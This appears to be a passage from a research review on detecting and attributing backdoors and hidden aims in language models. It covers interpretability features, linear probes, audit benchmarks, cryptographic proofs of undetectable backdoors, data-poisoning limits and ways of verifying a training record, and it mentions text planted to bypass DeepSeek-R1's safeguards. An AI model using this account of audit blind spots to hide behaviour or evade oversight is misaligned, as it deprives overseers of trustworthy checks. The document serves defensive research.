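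Even features that detected the trigger almost perfectly differed greatly in their effect on the model's output. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, one feature in the attention part identified the French trigger without error. But forcing features there on produced French for only 1% of ordinary prompts, and turning them off didn't reduce the switching to French at all. In the running total that passes from layer to layer, forcing one feature on produced French for 89% of ordinary prompts, and turning off a selected group reduced French after the trigger from 82% to 3%.

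A feature can be active whenever the trigger is present without causing what follows. It may only respond to the phrase, or reflect an output that the model has already selected. For instance, some features in the last layer were associated with common French words, but turning them off didn't stop the model from producing French. So an auditor can use a feature to detect a backdoor, but can't assume that turning the feature off will disable the backdoor. Control can also work in only one direction. In one test, turning features off eliminated the switch to German, but forcing them on almost never produced German.

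Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed the triggers, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the triggers. Some of the features still recognised the triggers well. But the researchers found those features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a real auditor couldn't do. They conclude that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour still requires examples containing the trigger.

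### Linear probes

A linear probe is simpler than an autoencoder and looks for one thing only. The examiner collects internal states h from prompts that activate the backdoor and from prompts that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

w = average h (backdoor active) − average h (inactive).

The score for a new prompt is w · h. A high score means the model's state resembles the states in which the backdoor was active.

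Reese and colleagues tested such probes on backdoors in 40 language models. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The results hardly changed when they added the last word of the trigger to some of the clean prompts, so that a probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising that word. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth layer, long before the model had produced its answer.

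The probes did best when the planted reply came directly after the trigger in training, with an average AUC of 0.998. When the reply could appear anywhere later in the text, the average fell to 0.865. An aim that affects a model's behavior in different ways might be even harder to detect, though these tests didn't include one.

The main limitation is that every probe was trained on labelled examples of the backdoor it was meant to detect. A company that already knows a trigger could use a probe to watch for it, but someone looking for an unknown aim has no labelled examples to train on. Lamerton and Roger mention a more hopeful result from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected sleeper agents with simple probes. It is unclear whether this would work on a model trained to deceive its auditors.

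### From test models to real ones

How well an audit tool works depends heavily on how the test model was trained. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools revealed the quirk easily in some of these models and hardly at all in others.

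Most test models acquire their hidden behaviour, or quirk, through brief extra training on that behaviour alone. Szablewski and colleagues used a more realistic method. They mixed the quirk into the developer's own post-training data and repeated that stage of training, which they could do because OLMo's developer publishes its data. Quirks were often harder to detect in the resulting models than in the others, and generally much harder still in models that had learned them from another model's answers.

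Poor test models can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many such models had lost general abilities in training. One set had learned to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, and gave no explanation when asked for one. Across 19 of the submarine-style models, the logit lens, which turns internal states into likely words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This is compatible with the findings of Szablewski and colleagues, since a model can keep its abilities and still have learned its quirk in an unrealistically concentrated way. Together, these results mean that a tool's score on test models could be too high or too low.

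Behaviours that nobody planted may be a different problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from ordinary models and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma, for example, misjudged the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

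They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, than with the conversation alone, although all three kinds of tool had helped in audit games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it brings in a concept that is missing from the prompt. For example, a model trained to guard a secret word may represent that word even when nobody has mentioned it. With a natural behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, and the tools rarely show how it leads to the result. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden aim, so this is only indirect evidence about audits.

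The test results therefore probably apply best to a loyalty that someone added to a public model with a quick fine-tune. A company or state that mixed a loyalty into its own post-training could produce a model closer to Szablewski and colleagues' harder ones. A bias absorbed from state media might behave more like Gemma's mistake.

An audit that finds nothing is only moderately reassuring. Suppose an auditor thinks it 10% likely that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds such aims 58% of the time, as in AuditBench's best set-up, a negative result should lower the estimate to about 4.5%. At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest group, the estimate would fall only to about 8%.

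Real audits raise false alarms, but AuditBench can't measure how often because all 56 of its models had a planted behaviour. An auditor that always makes ten guesses would also make ten about a clean model.

An audit can also find a fault that nobody intended. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted, they found that some models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. A bug had put users' messages where the assistant's answers belonged in about 11% of the training pairs for the stronger concealment method. The fault disappeared after the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models. They could tell it was an accident because they had the data and knew how they had made it. An outsider with only the weights would have seen the same strange replies but would have had to guess the cause.

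## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

An audit may find nothing only because the auditor's tools are too weak. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, better tools would not always help. Unlike an experiment such as AuditBench, which covers only the tools its designers tried, these proofs cover every test of a given kind, including tests nobody has invented yet. However, they apply to much simpler models than today's chatbots, and most assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

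### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Because training starts from random weights, one honest procedure can produce many different files. So can a dishonest procedure that plants a backdoor. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the two procedures, runs the chosen one and gives the resulting file to an examiner, whose test either flags it or passes it. The test's advantage is its detection rate minus its false positive rate:

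advantage = P(flag | backdoored) − P(flag | honest).

A test that ignores the file has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient, roughly, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The file may contain evidence of a computationally undetectable backdoor, but extracting it would take impractically long. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test has more than a small advantage, even with unlimited computing power. The file then contains hardly any evidence of the backdoor.

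Mathematicians call the largest advantage that any test can have the total variation distance between the two procedures. Imagine that each procedure could produce only three files:

| File | Honest procedure | Backdooring procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 25% |

The best test flags file C and nothing else. It catches 25% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones, so the distance is 0.05. The general formula adds up the differences over all possible files and halves the total:

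distance = ½ Σ |P(file | backdoored) − P(file | honest)|.

At a distance of 0.01, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models can catch at most 6% of backdoored ones. If a coin flip decides whether an examiner gets an honest or a backdoored model, the examiner can guess which it is correctly at most 50.5% of the time. Such a small distance rules out reliable detection, though a test could still catch one backdoored model in a hundred without ever flagging an honest one.

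### The first proofs

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, put these ideas on a cryptographic footing. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter a few details of any application so that the model approves it. They proved that such a backdoor can be computationally undetectable in three settings:

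| What the examiner has | Which models | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | The planted clique problem is hard |

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in high-dimensional grids, and they underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Cosine and ReLU are simple functions that a neural network applies to the numbers in its hidden layer.

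The black-box result relies on the same principle as digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with access to the weights. The trigger searches described earlier therefore couldn't succeed against it. However, Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the part of the model that checks the signature, so someone examining the weights might discover that the model has a backdoor and still be unable to trigger it.

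The white-box constructions hide the backdoor's existence, but only in small networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing the training data wouldn't expose this kind of backdoor, because the data is clean.

The paper's summary claim that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is therefore broader than what its white-box theorems prove. Developers go on to train all the layers of most networks, and the paper leaves open whether a white-box backdoor could survive that training. These backdoors also have a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger the model on any other.

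Later work extends the white-box results to other models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, provided the developer then scrambles the finished model with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. It also covers language models, under a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text. The proof compares scrambled models with other scrambled models, so it has little bearing on ordinary open-weight releases. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical, and the scrambling is far too inefficient for practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a computational result for pretrained image classifiers, in which the clean models used for comparison have random noise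 added to their weights.

### A theorem about deep networks

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a statistical result for a class of networks with many layers. If the network takes n numbers as input and its first layer reduces them to m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about

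√(m/n).

An image with n = 1,000,000 pixels and a first layer with m = 100 outputs would give √(m/n) = 0.01. This ignores logarithmic factors, which would raise the figure to about 0.03, and a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The limit doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption, so it would hold even if someone solved the lattice problems.

The backdoor lets its holder take any input and produce a different one that gives almost the same model output. This could fool a system that recognises things by comparing them with known examples. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, the model's output for an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to its output for the original picture than to that for another boot.

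Honest models also contain such pairs of inputs by chance, which helps explain why a backdoored model doesn't stand out. But the dishonest trainer knows how to produce them, and if lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody else can efficiently find even one pair that comes anywhere near as close. The secret holder's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with n/m. (The same secret could let an honest developer prove that it trained the model.) This advantage matters because a backdoor can be undetectable without being useful. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in the cosine networks from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger misleading inputs than the key provides.

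The √(m/n) limit is also close to the best possible for this kind of backdoor, because a simple test that adds the squares of all the first-layer weights has an advantage of roughly that order. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, the sum averages 100 million for honest models and about 100 less for backdoored ones. But the sum typically varies by about 14,000 from one honest model to the next, so the test is nearly useless.

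The theorem guarantees much less for smaller networks. The clothing pictures had 784 pixels and the first layer reduced them to 256 numbers, so the bound on the distance is √(256/784) = 0.57 even without the logarithmic factors. A bound that high would not rule out quite a good test. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of the distance in real networks to future work.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover language models

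The theorem requires the model's first layer to consist of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, stay frozen throughout training, and have fewer outputs than inputs. Some real systems use such layers because they shrink the data while roughly preserving the distances between inputs. The proof needs such a layer because the dishonest trainer changes only how its random numbers are drawn. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other random layers would also work, but they haven't proved it.

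The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. If they could merge inputs that the first layer had kept apart, people might find pairs of inputs with matching outputs without solving a hard problem. This condition usually excludes networks that reduce an image to one of ten categories, so the demonstration used a model that outputs a long list of numbers describing the image.

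Inputs must also be whole numbers within a limited range, as the brightness values of pixels usually are. If any fraction were allowed, anyone could use ordinary algebra to find different inputs that produce the same output from the first layer.

Language models take tokens, which are easy to represent as whole numbers, but they don't meet the other two conditions. Training adjusts their first table of weights along with all the others. Their later layers have to ignore many differences between inputs, since two wordings of the same question should usually get the same answer. The theorem also covers only feedforward networks, which have no attention.

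Even if a language model met all the conditions, the backdoor would make two inputs produce similar outputs. It wouldn't make the model write insecure code or recommend Brand K's kettles. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether anyone can hide such behaviour undetectably in a language model.

### What poisoned examples can't hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about backdoors that come from training data. Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs are triggers. An attacker who poisons the data teaches the model this rule with labelled examples that pair triggers with the planted reply and other inputs with normal replies. If the attack works, the trained model also gives the planted reply to new triggers, and rarely to other inputs.

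If poisoning the training data can teach a model a rule for which inputs are triggers, then anyone with the labelled examples can learn that rule by running the attacker's training procedure. They can predict whether a new input is a trigger by checking whether the resulting model gives the planted reply. So poisoning can install only rules that can be learned efficiently, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover them. Including a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

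Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it depended on all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret number, and on the remainder after dividing their sum by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's and defender's models sorted new lists with these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

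| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| All 16 numbers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on those lists, but they couldn't apply the rule to new lists. The pattern also held for three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. On average, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

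The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide them, and suggests that they might come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigating an incident. Someone examining a newly released model may have neither source. If they ran the model on a million ordinary prompts and saw nothing wrong, the simplest rule that fits those results would be that nothing is a trigger.

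In one experiment, Kaneko used a trigger-search tool to find likely triggers and labelled them by running the model. This worked well when the backdoor required up to eight phrases to appear together, but most runs failed at ten. The search also relied on knowing the planted reply.

The theorem covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, which is different from detecting a backdoor. A defender with thousands of known triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor, and learning the rule helps them block triggers they haven't seen. Without any known triggers, a defender can't use the theorem to find out whether a model is clean.

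Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectability, because those backdoors enter through the random numbers or the weights, not through labels. A developer can control the random numbers and weights, unlike a stranger who posts documents on the web. The theorem also doesn't seem to cover some data poisoning, because it requires the training inputs to be of the same kind as those on which the backdoor is later tested. The number lists that taught a model to answer ordinary questions in German don't meet this condition. The theorem also requires a quick way to tell whether the backdoor has been activated, and there is none for a subtle bias like the shopping assistant's.

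### Checking one input at a time

A defender may only need to decide whether a particular input is a trigger, rather than judge the whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task as a game in which the defender receives a model and a single input. The attacker first chooses a function, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker must change the function's answer to the trigger while leaving nearly all its other answers unchanged. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and altered functions impossible to tell apart.

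The defender can provably win efficiently if the function belongs to an efficiently learnable class. The defender trains several new models, each on the suspect model's answers to a small random set of inputs, which is unlikely to include any whose answers were altered. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about the input in question, that input is probably a trigger.

An even quicker defence sometimes works for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can flag any input that takes the tree unusually many questions.

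However, Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general programs of reasonable size. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so the positive results don't guarantee a defence for these networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. The paper credits this analogy to Or Zamir.

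Their approach builds on an old way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting numbers gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. The user never asks for x + y directly, so the method works even if the program gets that sum wrong.

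Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can clean models if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. The cleaned model then gives essentially the same answers as a clean model defined without reference to the suspect one, so the attacker has almost no influence over them. The defender needs only black-box access to the suspect model and a check that it is accurate on average. The patterns covered include functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and some shallow decision trees. Some assumption like this is necessary because no method can work for every pattern.

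For a linear formula with n inputs, training a new model would take at least on the order of n labelled examples. Cleaning an answer takes none, and the number of queries to the suspect model doesn't grow with n. The drawback is a loss of accuracy. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic method needs a suspect model whose error on most inputs is no more than δ/(20n). When n is 1,000, that is 1/20,000 of the error guaranteed for the cleaned answers. An improved version loses less accuracy if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

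None of this applies directly to chatbots, because no simple formula gives the correct reply to a message. Huang and colleagues' method of installing a new backdoor and then training it away does work on language models, but without a guarantee.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered other remedies in their 2022 paper. One is further training, which might disrupt a backdoor. However, they proved that someone can rewrite any network so that standard training no longer changes it, though a user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect. Another remedy is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and larger alterations make answers to ordinary inputs worse.

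The remaining option is for the trainer to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply or several parties could generate together. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself, and the method doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer's expertise to design the training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no say in its training, so the developer would have to choose to provide such a proof.

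## Proving that a behaviour was planted on purpose

A developer could clear itself of some suspicions by proving how it trained a model. Someone who accuses a developer, or anyone else, of planting a behaviour has more to prove, because they must show that the model has the behaviour, that particular training data caused it, and that somebody supplied the data for that purpose.

Counting the shopping assistant's recommendations could show that it favours Brand K. Suppose its training data also contains 300 glowing reviews of Brand K's kettles. To show that the reviews caused the bias, an accuser would need to know what the assistant would have recommended without them. Even then, the reviews might come from a marketing department that wanted to influence shoppers and never thought about AI, or from someone who hoped a developer would collect them. Evidence of intent therefore usually has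 to come from outside the model, for example from messages, payments or a log of who changed a dataset.

Sometimes the person who planted a behaviour says they did it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek-R1 later trained on. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Pliny co-wrote an account of the operation, so the intent isn't in doubt. It is harder for outsiders to confirm that the text had this effect, because only DeepSeek could train a copy of R1 without it for comparison. DeepSeek apparently had no part in the plan, so proof that someone planted a behaviour doesn't necessarily implicate the developer.

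A deliberately planted behaviour may also be harmless. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that developers could use their undetectable backdoor to prove authorship. The developer reveals a secret input, and anyone can check that the model gives nearly the same output for that input and for an input of all zeros. The check takes two queries, but it works only for the restricted class of networks covered by their theorem.

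### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A working trigger doesn't prove intent, because a model can also develop one by accident, which is called a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have soccer fields and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could mislead the model by building a soccer field on a base. The field would then work like a trigger, although nobody had tampered with the model or its data. Reese and colleagues prefer to call such cases "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent.

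The researchers looked for real examples in a model fine-tuned on satellite images. The model's error rate on military facilities differed by about 14 standard errors between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. The researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The hour may not be the cause, since a similar gap appeared for one band of map zones.

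Several detectors can also wrongly flag the same clean model. Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the TrojAI teams misjudged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of all clean models. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets in use. It isn't clear whether the reviews cause real weaknesses or just confuse detectors. *EX-RAY* (2021), a paper on telling natural and planted backdoors apart, found that one scanner could flag over 400 of 552 clean image models when it allowed for large triggers, because a large enough patch can mislead many normal classifiers.

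Researchers disagree about how closely natural weaknesses resemble planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reported that natural weaknesses are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones. Reese and colleagues found a difference when they searched for small patches that would make a model misread traffic signs. Both clean and poisoned models had such patches, but planted triggers worked almost always, while no patch worked more than 80% of the time unless the search had rediscovered a planted trigger.

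A trigger that never fails is therefore more suspicious than one that works half the time. But an unreliable trigger isn't evidence that the behaviour arose by accident, since some of the backdoors planted for ToxScreen worked only 5% of the time. The comparison also comes from image models, and Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in language models.

### Why most alarms could be false

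Suppose a website hosts 10,000 fine-tuned models, of which 10 have a backdoor. A detector that catches 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean ones would be expected to give these results:

| | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8.5 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 1.5 | 9,770 |

The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

8.5 / (8.5 + 220) = 3.7%.

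The detector's rates come from Bulut, whose language-model reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. All of them were versions of one model with 270 million weights, and nobody knows whether the rates would hold for larger models or other backdoors. The figure of 10 in 10,000 is invented. Because the false positive rate is based on only seven false alarms, the actual rate could be about 4%, which would mean about 400 wrongly flagged models.

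For a flag to be right more often than wrong, the false positive rate would have to be below 8.5/9,990, or 0.085%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, researchers would have to test it on about 3,500 clean models without a false alarm.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If another detector with the same rates checked the flagged models and its errors were independent, about seven backdoored and five clean models would remain. The grocery reviews suggest that detectors' errors are not always independent, so a better follow-up would be a different kind of test, such as trying a suspected trigger. Even confirming the trigger would show only that the behaviour exists, not that someone planted it on purpose.

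### Checking a record of the training

To show that particular data caused a behaviour, an accuser first has to know what data the developer used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to prove to a verifier what data it used. The developer hands over a transcript containing the training data, code, settings and checkpoints saved during training.

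The checkpoints divide the training run into segments. To test segment i, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data listed for that segment and compares the resulting weights, Ŵᵢ, with the developer's next checkpoint, Wᵢ. Small differences in how hardware rounds numbers mean that the two never match exactly. The verifier therefore divides the mismatch by the average distance that the weights moved in the two runs:

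error = |Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ| / ½(|Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁| + |Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁|).

If the error is small, the verifier accepts the segment.

A government that repeated the whole training run for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The verifier instead re-runs a few segments and applies a test that takes less computation to the rest. The test works because a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets it. If the transcript is accurate, the model's advantage on a segment's data should be greatest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. Applying this test to 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

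A dishonest developer might try to construct a second, innocent dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices, from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training documents and r is a random number that the developer picks. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that changes completely if the input changes at all. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later deletes an embarrassing document from the transcript, the seed changes, and the resulting data order no longer matches the checkpoints.

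Choi and colleagues tested their methods on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. The tests detected transcripts that joined two separate runs, contained fake checkpoints made by averaging, or listed data the model had never seen. Undisclosed extra data was harder to detect because verifiers can't test the model on text they don't have. But when the researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, the weights moved noticeably further than in other segments, and re-running the segment confirmed the difference.

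A planted backdoor can be much smaller than that. The 250 backdoor documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training run made up 0.00016% of the data. If a developer hid all of them in one of 18 segments, they would be about 0.003% of that segment, less than 1/1,700 of the 5% in the experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It may also miss small direct edits to the weights, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

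If the developer lists the poisoned documents openly, the transcript is honest and passes every test. The verifier then knows the list is at least largely complete, and investigators have a real dataset to search.

### Keeping the record honest

Later work makes it harder to rewrite the record after training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, have the trainer publish a hash of each batch of checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will re-run. If a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier picks k at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

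1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If one segment in a thousand is fake, checking a hundred segments would catch it only about 10% of the time. The formula also holds only if a fake segment fails the check, and a segment with a few extra documents might pass.

SciCheck also compares statistics from the submitted run with those from the verifier's own run. Verification then takes between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, which would be prohibitive for a large language model. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks with at most 500,000 weights, and their method wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. An accuser who treated every rejection as proof of cheating would therefore face the same false-alarm problem as with backdoor detectors.

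Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records that would also help establish who was responsible. Developers would log every change to a dataset, store the originals so that nobody can alter them, record where each document came from, and note which model wrote any synthetic text. More than one person would have to approve each change. Such a log could identify the employee who added the kettle reviews, though it might not show why they added them.

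Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving snapshots at every training step but expect this to create major storage problems. For a model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, a million snapshots of the weights alone would take up 16 petabytes. They also warn that if auditors can't reproduce a training run, they may struggle to rule out foul play.

### Attestation by hardware

A verifier would have less to re-run if the computer produced trustworthy evidence of what it had done. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that software outside it can't read or alter. This environment can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), trusting the signature ultimately depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer.

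Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use this to link a model to its training data without publishing either. The data is usually too large for protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk where someone could tamper with it. The program therefore hashes each record d at the moment it uses it, together with the record's position in the dataset, and multiplies the results:

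data hash = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) (mod q),

where q is a large prime number. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the program can read records at random, as training requires. Replacing a record or moving it to another position changes the result. The attestation then covers the hashes of the data, the settings and the finished model.

Training GPT-2 this way took 425 minutes instead of 401. But Chantasantitam and colleagues used a single Nvidia GPU and leave proofs for training across many machines to future work. They also assume that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described, and they exclude physical attacks. That exclusion matters because a developer under suspicion may own the building where the machines are.

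Two other designs run most of the computation on ordinary hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training large models entirely inside a protected processor is often impractical, so its design uses ordinary GPUs for the heavy calculations. The protected processor supplies the random numbers, updates the weights and recalculates randomly chosen parts of the GPUs' work to check them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses similar spot checks for fine-tuning. The provider commits to hashes of intermediate states, and customers can later have a protected processor recompute parts of the run without seeing the weights themselves. Spot checks can miss a change confined to a small part of the training.

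### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it, and it needs no trusted chip. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a secret dataset produced a model. However, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be practical for language models. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run would take more than six months.

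Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a model's test score instead. The developer commits to a set of weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the model achieves on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. But the proof doesn't cover the training data or the training steps, and anyone can already run such tests on an open-weight model without a proof.

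Other proposals try to cover the training data as well. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs for fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining, and ties them to a list of data that the developer has committed to. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answer to the dataset behind the model without proving every step in between. Either could help show which data a developer used, but not whether that data was poisoned or why the developer chose it.

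Except for Liang and colleagues' tests of finished models, these methods rely on evidence that the developer must create or preserve during training. Outsiders have no such evidence for most open-weight models already released.

### Random numbers as a loophole

Even a complete and honest record of the training data may not reveal tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can run the agreed program on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor in certain small networks by choosing the random numbers dishonestly. Showing the customer those numbers afterwards doesn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly chosen ones.

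A verifier who repeated such a training run from the declared starting weights would get the declared result and approve the run. Hardware attestation has the same gap if the developer can supply the random numbers. The verifier could close this gap by supplying the numbers instead, as mentioned earlier.

Choi and colleagues designed their seed to prevent faked transcripts, but it should also make this kind of tampering much harder, because a developer who must derive the starting weights from a hash can't choose them freely. The developer could try many values of r and keep the most convenient result, but this is very unlikely to produce the hidden pattern that the backdoors in the 2022 proofs need. Nobody has shown that such a backdoor is possible in an ordinary language model, so poisoned documents are the more pressing concern.

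### What fully open releases allow

If a developer publishes everything, anyone can act as the verifier. Choi and colleagues could test their method on Pythia, a family of open models, because its makers had published the exact order of the training data. OLMo's developer also publishes the training data and their order, and the Apertus team publishes checkpoints from each main stage.

An investigator who finds a suspicious trigger in one of these models can search the dataset for it, look up where the matching documents came from, and check which checkpoints show the behaviour. If the documents seem responsible, the investigator can retrain the model without them. Banaei et al. and Szablewski et al. have already repeated a stage of training on OLMo models with chosen examples added rather than removed.

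Repeating a full run takes a lot of computing but is possible. Pretraining the smaller Apertus model takes about 7 × 10²³ calculations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token, or roughly three weeks on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Starting from the last checkpoint before the suspicious documents would save part of that. Hu and colleagues found that the same backdoor can work much more often after one training run than after another, so one repetition may not be enough.

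The result can also mislead. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the investigator removed only 500, the other 500 might keep the backdoor working, and the removed documents would seem unrelated to it. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor shows the opposite problem. Removing the clean number lists would have removed the behaviour, although nobody had tampered with those lists. An investigator therefore needs to know both how the model behaves without a set of documents and what it learns from them.

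Poisoned text is hard to find even in an open dataset. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that if a filter catches 99% of poisoned text, an attacker could still succeed by planting 29 million tokens, which is 0.000029% of the corpus in their example. A stricter filter would also flag harmless text. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset, investigators would have 15 billion tokens to check. Banerjee and Aarne think searching for the source of one known behaviour is more manageable, but they list this as an open problem too.

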